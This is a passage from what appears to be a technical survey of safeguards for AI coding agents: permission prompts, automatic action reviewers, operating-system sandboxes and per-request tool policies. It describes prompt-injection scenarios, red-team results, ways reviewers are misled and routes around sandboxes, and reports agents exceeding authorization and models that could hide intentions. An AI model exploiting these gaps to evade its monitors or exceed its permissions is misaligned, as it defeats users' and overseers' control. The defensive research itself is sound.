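Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application would run the tool without enforcing human approval. The share falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, are added. Both figures are shares of possible pairs rather than of actual calls, so an obscure chat program counts as much as VS Code.

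Changing the hosts would help far more than changing the plugins. If every host prompted the user unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. If every host passed plugins' questions on to the user, it would fall only to 56.7%, because so few plugins ask any. The calculation assumes honest plugins, and the extra prompts would be worth the interruption only if people read them. Many would be unnecessary. Among tools that the researchers' filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

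### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful user would have approved them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates aren't a fair comparison.

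The settings users choose are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Others write broad allow rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything that starts with an interpreter such as `python`. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the combined total is either nearly half of all users or about a quarter. The two kinds of rule are almost equivalent, because a Python program can start any other program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable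 minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex, the company's coding agent, run every command that began with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex session with its safeguards off.

A single click can create an allow rule that lasts for months. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" choices reduce interruptions but silently expand what the agent may do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If a host offers to stop asking after the tenth approval, the user could therefore accept a lasting rule out of momentary impatience.

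Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than among the rest. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since heavier users could both hear of more incidents and approve more. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey is better evidence that careless approval is common than of what causes it.

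Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without a close look. Approval prompts are seldom as concrete as a diff. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. For `run_script`, the notes program could at least show what the script will change and whether the user can undo it.

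Policies that users write in advance may not work any better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own policies blocked fewer of the agent's excesses than either approving each action or using an automatic reviewer.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly compared people with auto mode, its automatic reviewer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

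The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved roughly 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts would therefore help, but probably not enough.

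The testers were working on someone else's project, had no files of their own to lose, and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete their company's database. Each tester saw only one obvious planted command, so the results reveal little about ambiguous cases. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article gives no rate of false blocks for these sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught 100% of the planted commands. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a better study would be unlikely to reverse it for commands this obvious.

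Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

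### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional feature of Claude Code in March 2026. By late November, Anthropic's *permission modes* listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and Claude reads a web page that tells it to send the project's passwords to an unfamiliar address. The request can fail at several points:

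1. A probe scans the page before Claude reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to Claude's context, but the text stays in.
2. If Claude tries to send the passwords anyway, the host checks its permission rules. It ignores allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as a rule for all `python` commands, until the user leaves auto mode.
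3. The host approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. Sending data to an outside address is neither, so the call goes to the classifier, a separate model that reviews actions.
4. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass here and run.
5. If the first answer is to block, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
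6. If the classifier still blocks the call, Claude receives a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the host asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`. The host removes everything else Claude wrote, because it could lead the classifier to approve a bad call, for instance by stating that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, since a stranger may have written them. In the example, the classifier can identify the bad call without receiving the malicious page, because sending passwords to an unfamiliar address is not part of the test repair the user requested.

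If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested other arrangements before accepting this limitation. When the classifier also received Claude's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had gone too far. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

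The classifier treats an action as unauthorized unless the user has approved it, even if it would serve the user's goal. To approve a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on a shared server, the user has to name the branch; saying "you can force-push" isn't enough. If the user forbids something in conversation, such as pushing changes, the classifier will block it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the prohibition is lost if the host shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a prohibition must be guaranteed.

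Falling back to a person works only if someone is there. In March, Anthropic wrote that a run without a user interface would end after too many blocked actions. The current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. An agent left running overnight can therefore keep trying alternatives, and the classifier has to block every bad one.

Under a setting called Code Mode, Claude writes code that makes tool calls, and the classifier reviews the code once before it runs instead of reviewing each call. Deny rules still apply to those calls, but Claude can write shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

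### What the tests measured

Anthropic's results from March show why the classifier has two stages.

| Test material | One-word answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% falsely blocked | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

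The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also allows a larger number of dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for approval. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

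The 17% is about nine of 52 cases. With so small a sample, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A false-block rate of 0.4% seems negligible, but it adds up in long sessions. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If calls were independent, slightly more than half of such sessions would therefore have at least one false block. Real calls aren't independent. A classifier that doesn't recognize a company's internal server will probably block every call to it, so the false blocks fall in fewer sessions and make each of those more annoying. An isolated false block usually requires only one retry, so the rate is tolerable as long as the agent can find another way to do the work.

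*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an outside test, used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instructions left open which objects the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions that followed, much worse than Anthropic's figure of 17%. The tasks were meant to be difficult, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

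The design also had a gap because the classifier didn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something in the researchers' test. If the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. Of the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

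Claude Code still approves most edits in the working folder without review. But when Claude commits or pushes a change, the classifier now also checks what the change would do once someone runs it. This catches, for instance, an edited deployment script that would send a password elsewhere. It doesn't help if the edited file takes effect as soon as Claude saves it.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. On these, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from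 12% to 7%, but the results on the unseen attacks are better evidence of improvement because the total includes attacks Anthropic had worked on.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures of its own, but it raises the question of when a reviewer should step in, which also applies to the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test. The reviewer can block a risky change when the agent introduces it, or wait until something runs or publishes it. Blocking early will stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the change.

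Auto mode's most impressive result came from Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Those attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, so a few percent of new kinds of attack could still succeed. The result is also little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks off.

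Within weeks, the security researcher Rehberger published an attack that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that a variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. As Rehberger acknowledges, fifteen runs are too few to establish a general rate, but they do show that attacks can succeed in other scenarios even when none succeed in one set.

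Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, distrusts such reviewers in principle. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), he argued that protection by a model can't be deterministic, and preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on file access and network connections. He also pointed out that auto mode let Claude install any package already on the project's list. If an attacker has taken over one of those packages, an ordinary install command downloads harmful code.

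After seeing the August results, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against a malicious package that came with instructions to run a second program before the tests. This is a fair objection, because the user asked for the tests and the command looks like a normal part of running them. To detect the attack, the classifier would need information about what the second program does.

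### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar reviewer for Codex. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and blocks the network, and Auto-review examines only requests to go outside those limits. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier reviews most shell commands that no rule has settled, whether or not they run in a sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference between manual approval and Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720 requests.

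OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added injections that deleted or altered data, the second rate dropped to 90.2%, though they judged most of the additional misses too minor to block. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of its 52 cases, but those came from real sessions, so the figures aren't enough to tell which reviewer is better.

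In Trajectory Labs' test, Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Auto mode had much less room to lower the rate because the models it was tested with already resisted almost all the attacks. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published it.

OpenAI's researchers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to ever offer firm guarantees. They add that a model that hides its intentions could word a request so that it looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

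Auto-review also doesn't protect people who have turned approvals off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles prompts that would otherwise go to the user, so it has nothing to review when the approval setting is "never".

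## Operating-system sandboxes for agents and plugins

The operating system can limit what a tool call does even when the user has turned approvals off. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then checks whether that process is allowed what it requested. This check doesn't depend on the text that led to the call, so the result is the same whether the model misread a request, went too far or acted on a stranger's invitation.

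A sandbox limits what the kernel lets a program do. Suppose the notes program runs every script in a sandbox that can only read the notes folder and write to an export folder. A script started by a malicious invitation can't upload the notes or read the user's keys. It can still fill the export folder with unwanted files, because the kernel can't distinguish them from files the user wants.

Many agents check file access in their own code instead of relying on an operating-system sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user, the tools are system calls and the agent's own code is the kernel. A real kernel has more privileges than the programs it checks, so a faulty program can't switch the checks off. The researchers examined four agents, including one designed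 for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. In all four, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed outside input.

### Choosing the process to confine

A sandbox applies to a process and normally to everything that process starts. The developer therefore has to decide where it begins.

The easiest choice is to confine only the commands that the agent starts. The agent keeps its connection to the model and its access to the user's settings, so it needs few changes. In the notes program, this would confine the scripts that `run_script` starts, but not `export_file`, which is a function inside the program. It wouldn't confine plugins either, because the host starts them separately.

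A host can also give each plugin its own sandbox. A calendar plugin needs access to one server and no files, while a plugin that searches notes needs one folder and no network. When a plugin's tools have very different needs, the plugin's server can run each tool call as a separate process with its own limits. Separate sandboxes limit what a command can do, but a calendar entry can still influence the command.

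A single sandbox around the whole agent covers its built-in file tools and any faults in its parser, but it has to permit everything that any part of the agent needs. For the notes program, that means access to both the private notes and the network, so an attacker who took over any part would have both. The best arrangement is an outer sandbox around the agent with narrower ones around its tools, though it takes the most work.

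### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

The sandbox mechanism in macOS is called Seatbelt. A host writes a profile, a list of rules that allow or deny operations, and starts a program under it. A careful profile denies everything by default and allows what the program needs, such as reading system libraries and writing to one project folder.

Rules can use patterns, so a profile can allow access to a project folder but deny any file in it named `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. If several rules match, Seatbelt applies the last one, so a rule allowing the whole folder would override an earlier rule denying `.env` files. Seatbelt follows symbolic links before matching paths, so a link with a harmless name doesn't get around a rule about the file it leads to.

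Apple has deprecated the interface that applies these profiles, so developers can't rely on it remaining available. Commey notes that deployed agents use it anyway. If Apple removed it, several products would need a new sandbox on the Mac.

### Landlock and seccomp on Linux

On Linux, a process can use Landlock to give up access to everything except certain folders and network ports. It doesn't need administrator rights, which is useful on a developer's laptop. But Landlock grants access to whole folder trees and can't exclude a single file inside one. To keep a `.env` file from an agent that works in the same folder, a developer would need another mechanism, such as giving the agent a view of the folder without that file.

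Seccomp filters system calls. It can forbid a kind of call outright, or pause a call while another process, the supervisor, decides what to do. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two mechanisms in a sandbox for agents' commands. It gives the kernel every rule it can settle before the program starts, such as which folders are readable. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as which address a program is trying to reach.

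Suppose an agent installs packages for a project and then tests it. The installation needs the network, but the tests may not. The host can have Sandlock withdraw network access when the test program starts. The supervisor can also inspect the arguments of a new command, but Wang and Zheng use them only as a signal to tighten the rules, because a program's name doesn't establish what it does.

Such a supervisor could easily introduce a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because the kernel would read a network address again after the supervisor had approved it. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it can't check a call without such a race, it rejects the call. Sandlock refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12 because their version of Landlock lacks some of the protections Sandlock relies on.

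Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once at the start and keeps the result, so a later change to the name's address can't redirect the program. It can also limit which kinds of web request the program makes and which parts of a site it can reach. For encrypted traffic, these limits work only if the program accepts a certificate from Sandlock. Otherwise, the sandbox can't distinguish reading a page from uploading a file to the same server.

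Sandlock adds little delay. It added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. Docker, which packages programs in containers, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The Redis database ran at its normal speed under Sandlock. When the supervisor handled each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible difference compared with the time a language model call takes. Common tools such as Python and Node.js ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders.

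Sandlock's own developers measured these figures on one workstation. The sandbox was tested with ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or exceed a memory limit, and all ten gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they are little evidence that the sandbox would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng also assume that the agent that starts Sandlock is trustworthy, so Sandlock mainly protects against what the agent runs.

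### Virtual machines

A process in any of these sandboxes uses the same kernel as the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let it out, as Anthropic warns in its guidance on sandboxing. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor. For people who need this degree of isolation, Anthropic recommends either a virtual machine or gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the real one.

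The extra protection makes commands slower to start. Wang and Zheng estimate that a command takes about 6 milliseconds to start in Sandlock, 100 in Firecracker, a small, fast virtual machine, and 200 in gVisor. A coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so the delay would be noticeable if each one started a new machine. A host can avoid most of the delay by keeping one machine running, but then a command may find files that earlier commands left behind.

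Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines, rather than their own sandbox, for running hostile code on computers that several customers share. The case for using them on personal computers has also become stronger. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) cites language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason to develop small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

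### Agent accounts and the agent workspace on Windows

Windows has two overlapping sets of controls for agents. The older set gives each agent its own user account, so Windows can apply different file permissions to the agent and the user and record which of them took each action.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where an agent can operate programs while the user does something else. The agent's account has limited access to the user's personal folders, except for Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents access to all six. In later builds, the user can choose for each agent whether it may always use these folders, must ask every time or may never use them.

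This keeps an agent out of the less visible folders where programs store keys and login data. But many people keep their most private papers in Documents, and the choice applies to all six folders at once. A notes program that needs one subfolder would also get access to tax records and family photographs. The agent can also use programs installed for all users and open any folder that every signed-in account can open.

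Windows applies the same controls to plugins through the on-device registry, which lists the MCP servers available on the computer. Microsoft calls these servers agent connectors. Agents find connectors through the registry, and an MCP proxy in Windows relays the messages between them, so Windows can apply rules at a point that neither the agent nor the connector controls. By default, a connector in the registry runs inside the agent workspace, and Windows asks the user before an agent may use it. This default doesn't apply to a plugin that a host application starts directly.

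According to Microsoft's guide, last updated in December 2025, agent accounts and the workspace are experimental preview features. They are off by default, so few people would have had these protections without looking for them. Only an administrator can turn them on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

The newer set of controls, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), left preview on October 7, 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). Developers list the files and network destinations their software needs, and MXC enforces the list using the kind of container they choose. The agent can't change the list. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes an agent that updates a website. The agent can edit the site's files and read the server's configuration,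 but it can't change the configuration, even if that would be the quickest way to finish the job.

The lightest kind, the process container, uses a different mechanism on each system. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, it uses Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux, and methods based on AppContainer, Microsoft's existing way of restricting apps, on Windows. A session container, much like the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard. When Microsoft announced the preview in June, it planned to start with sessions without an interactive desktop, but the released version also suits agents that operate graphical programs.

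| Windows control | Status |
|---|---|
| Process and session containers | Released in October 2026 |
| Linux containers, through the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Released in October 2026 |
| Small virtual machines in MXC | Experimental |
| Company rules for process containers, set through Intune | Announced for later at the October release |
| Separate attribution of agents' and users' actions, through Entra | Announced for later at the October release |
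| Agent accounts, agent workspace and confined connectors | In preview and off by default in Microsoft's guide of December 2025 |

Intune and Entra are Microsoft's services for managing company computers and identities. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still describes Entra's role in the future tense.

MXC protects an agent on a Windows computer only if the agent's developer uses it. At release, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell supported MXC, and Exame lists Anthropic among the companies expected to follow. Developers can put a plugin, a single tool or the entire agent in a container. For a coding agent, however, Microsoft describes running the agent in the user's own session, where its tool calls can run in containers but the agent process keeps the user's access.

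Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists three modes a developer can choose from. Enforcement blocks forbidden operations, Learning blocks them and records each attempt, and Permissive records them but lets them through. The last two help a developer find out what an agent needs. But a Permissive log shows only what the agent did, which may include operations it shouldn't have performed, and a developer who copies the whole log into the rules will permit those too.

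*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* quotes the preview's documentation, which warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and called the default policies "overly permissive". On Windows, the preview couldn't block particular paths, and Microsoft listed filtering by network host as unsupported there. General availability is a reason to expect better protection, but developers should check the current documentation for these limits before relying on a container to stop an attacker.

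### An agent that has to ask for everything

Commey's prototype for macOS, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC, October 2026), goes much further than these products. It is designed to limit the damage when an attacker already controls the agent, including its code. The agent runs in a Seatbelt sandbox called a cell. There, the agent can load the system's libraries, read its own key and connect to one other program, the broker. It can't open the files in its own project folder, and even its messages to the model go through the broker.

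Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a link to the password file `.env`:

1. The agent signs the request with its key. The broker checks the signature and refuses a request it has already received. The signature is necessary because any program the user runs can connect to the broker.
2. The broker follows the link and finds that the request concerns `.env`.
3. It compares that file with its policy. Password files need approval, so it holds the request.
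4. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, with the reason for the approval and the agent's stated purpose.
5. If the reviewer agrees, the agent sends the request again with the approval's number. The broker works out the file afresh and continues only if everything still matches.
6. The broker records the authorization in a signed log, reads the file and records the outcome.

ZTAC ties each single-use approval to one agent, one tool, one exact set of parameters and one object, so the approval doesn't carry over if the name stays the same but the object changes. For a git commit, the object includes the changes staged at the time of approval. Two more attacks succeeded against a version of ZTAC that compared the request's wording but not the object.

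The protection is incomplete for some git commands. The record of a repository's state doesn't cover every branch, so an approved merge may bring in something other than what the reviewer saw. The broker also can't determine whether a commit is harmful. It shows the reviewer the requested action, but the stated purpose comes from the agent and may be misleading.

When the agent runs a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox, with rules generated from the same policy. The program has no network access and can't start other programs. The sandbox also blocks any action that the broker would have held for approval, because a running program can't request approval. Without this second set of rules, an agent could bypass the policy on password files by writing a short script to read them. When Commey removed the policy's path rules from the second sandbox, seven more attacks succeeded.

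### Results against 74 attacks

Commey scripted 74 attacks and checked whether each had reached its goal, such as sending a marked secret to a server or changing a file outside the project. With no defence, all 74 succeeded. Commey then tried a tool allowlist that checked the form of paths, the git commands and the network hosts, both alone and with a sandbox around the commands. The sandboxed commands could read any file but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access.

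| Attacks by type | Number | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded with command sandbox added | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other programs use later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
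| Agent process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

Adding the command sandbox stopped only ten more attacks, partly because programs in the sandbox could still read everything the user could. A product that also restricts reading should stop more.

The comparison also favours ZTAC because the last three types of attack, 21 attacks in all, target signatures, approvals and a confined agent process. The simpler designs don't have these features, so they were bound to fail. Of the other 53 attacks, 35 succeeded against the command sandbox and two against ZTAC, which is still a large difference. The ten direct attacks are realistic if an attacker has taken over the agent's code, for example through a flaw in its parser. Someone who can only influence the model's tool calls would find them harder to carry out.

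A reviewer might well approve some of the 14 attacks that ZTAC held for review, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved an obviously dangerous command. If the reviewer approved all 14, up to 16 attacks would succeed, far fewer than the 56 that got past the command sandbox. Real products with command sandboxes also show approval prompts, which Commey left out of the simpler designs, so some of those 56 would have triggered a prompt in practice.

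Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a secret to a server that the policy allowed the agent to contact. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but this catches only recognizable copies. An agent that is allowed to read a secret and send data out can disguise the secret in that data. To prevent this, a host has to keep the two permissions separate or track where data came from.

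The outer sandbox was essential. When Commey removed this cell but kept the broker, all ten direct attacks succeeded, because the agent could ignore the broker. Approvals stopped even more attacks. Without the rule that sensitive requests need a person's consent, 18 more attacks succeeded than against the full system. ZTAC therefore still relies on someone to read the prompts, though each prompt names the actual file or action being approved.

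The 74 attacks included reconstructions of ten incidents that other researchers published in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none of these ten, and the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

### What the confinement costs

Commey also tested ZTAC on 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests and committing changes. ZTAC completed 43, with eight approval prompts, while the simpler designs completed all 46. It failed when a Python program needed to start another program, create a virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) or read the password file.

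It did worse on longer jobs, completing four of seven workflows. Two failed because they needed another program or a virtual environment, and the third used a form of commit that ZTAC forbids because it can include changes made after the review. Many software projects start other programs whenever they are built or tested, so this limitation is more serious than a reader would expect from the result of 43 out of 46. Commey explains that allowing such programs safely would require guaranteeing that they all stop when the request ends, which is difficult on macOS.

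At eight prompts per 46 operations, a session of 200 similar operations would give the user about 35 prompts, enough for approval fatigue to become a concern. Commey simulated a reviewer that approved every request and didn't study real reviewers. A developer could reduce the number of prompts, for instance by allowing commits on an experimental branch.

The broker adds little delay compared with the time a single agent spends waiting for its model. A request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to prevent repeated requests. Starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual. The broker handles one request at a time, so several agents that share it could delay each other.

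ZTAC is a prototype by one author, Commey, who designed both the defence and the attacks. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC itself, and adding more attacks kept uncovering new gaps. All the tests used a single small Python project and scripted requests rather than a real agent. The allowlist and the command sandbox were only modelled on those in products, so the 66 and 56 successful attacks against them don't measure the security of Claude Code, Codex or any other product. The results are good evidence that checking the real object and confining the whole agent both help, but much weaker evidence of how well either would work in daily use.

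A Linux version would also need new work, because ZTAC's policy depends on exceptions for single files inside an open folder, which Landlock can't express.

### When the sandbox works and the attack succeeds

All eight attacks that left a file for another program succeeded against the command sandbox, although nothing broke out of it. The sandbox correctly let the agent write in the project folder, but the developer's own editor or git, which runs outside the sandbox, then acted on those files. Commey reports that most of the seven escapes published by a security company worked this way.

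A stronger sandbox, such as a virtual machine or a separate Windows account, doesn't solve this problem if it shares a project folder with the user. The sandbox limits where the agent can write, but the user's programs run outside it and will still act on the files in that folder.

A host can restrict which files the agent may write, as ZTAC does. Sandlock offers a more general method, which can keep a program's changes in a separate layer until the host accepts or discards them, so nothing outside the sandbox can act on them before they are accepted. The user still has to review the changes, and it is easy to accept a long list of changed files without reading it. Running the project's tests and builds inside the sandbox too would reduce the risk, because the agent's files would have fewer chances to run with the user's full rights.

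Services on the same computer cause a similar problem. A database or container manager may have more rights than the sandboxed process. If the process can connect to such a service, the service may carry out an action that the kernel would have blocked the process from taking directly. The kernel allows this because both the connection and the service's action are permitted. This is another confused deputy, similar to the way a web page started a program through AutoGen Studio.

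A sandbox that blocks all connections prevents attacks on local services, and the command sandbox in Commey's test stopped one. Many projects need a database to run their tests, so developers are often tempted to allow connections to local services. They can permit only the service that the tests need and give it a separate account with few rights.

ZTAC's broker is a powerful local service because it opens files and network connections that the agent can't. The design depends on the broker refusing the right requests. The broker and the small program that starts the cells total about 3,200 lines of code, excluding libraries. A person could review that much code, but a mistake in it could give the agent back the access that the cell took away.

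## Limiting tools by task and by where data came from

A sandbox can let a program connect to a mail server, but the kernel has no information about whether the user wanted a particular message sent. The same call may carry out the user's request or steal data. To distinguish the two, the host has to compare the call with the user's request or track where its arguments came from.

### Rules for a single request

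*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why a fixed permission list works badly for a general assistant. If the user says "email Alice an update", the assistant needs `send_email`. If the user wants a summary of unread mail, the assistant doesn't need that tool, and an injected instruction could make it use the tool to send the mail to a stranger. A list that permits everything the assistant might need will therefore permit too much for most requests.

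Progent gives each request its own policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool if the arguments meet certain conditions. In the notes program, one rule could allow `export_file` only for paths in the documents folder. For each call, Progent takes the following steps:

1. It collects the rules about that tool.
2. It tries the rules that forbid calls, then the ones that allow them, and applies the first whose conditions match the arguments.
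3. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

This check does not use a model. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation and a reminder of the user's request, so the agent can still finish the job.

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside text. However, the request may not contain enough information to show which tools the agent will need. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. One of the recent messages then contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, which would require `send_email`. Both Alice's request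 and the attacker's instruction reach the agent through tool results.

Progent deals with this by checking every change to the policy. After each tool call, a model first judges whether the policy might need an update, without reading the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy *P*′. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether

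*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy takes effect at once if it adds no permissions. Otherwise it needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. An attacker may fool the model that drafts the policy, but can't gain a permission unless a person approves it or a setting allows it.

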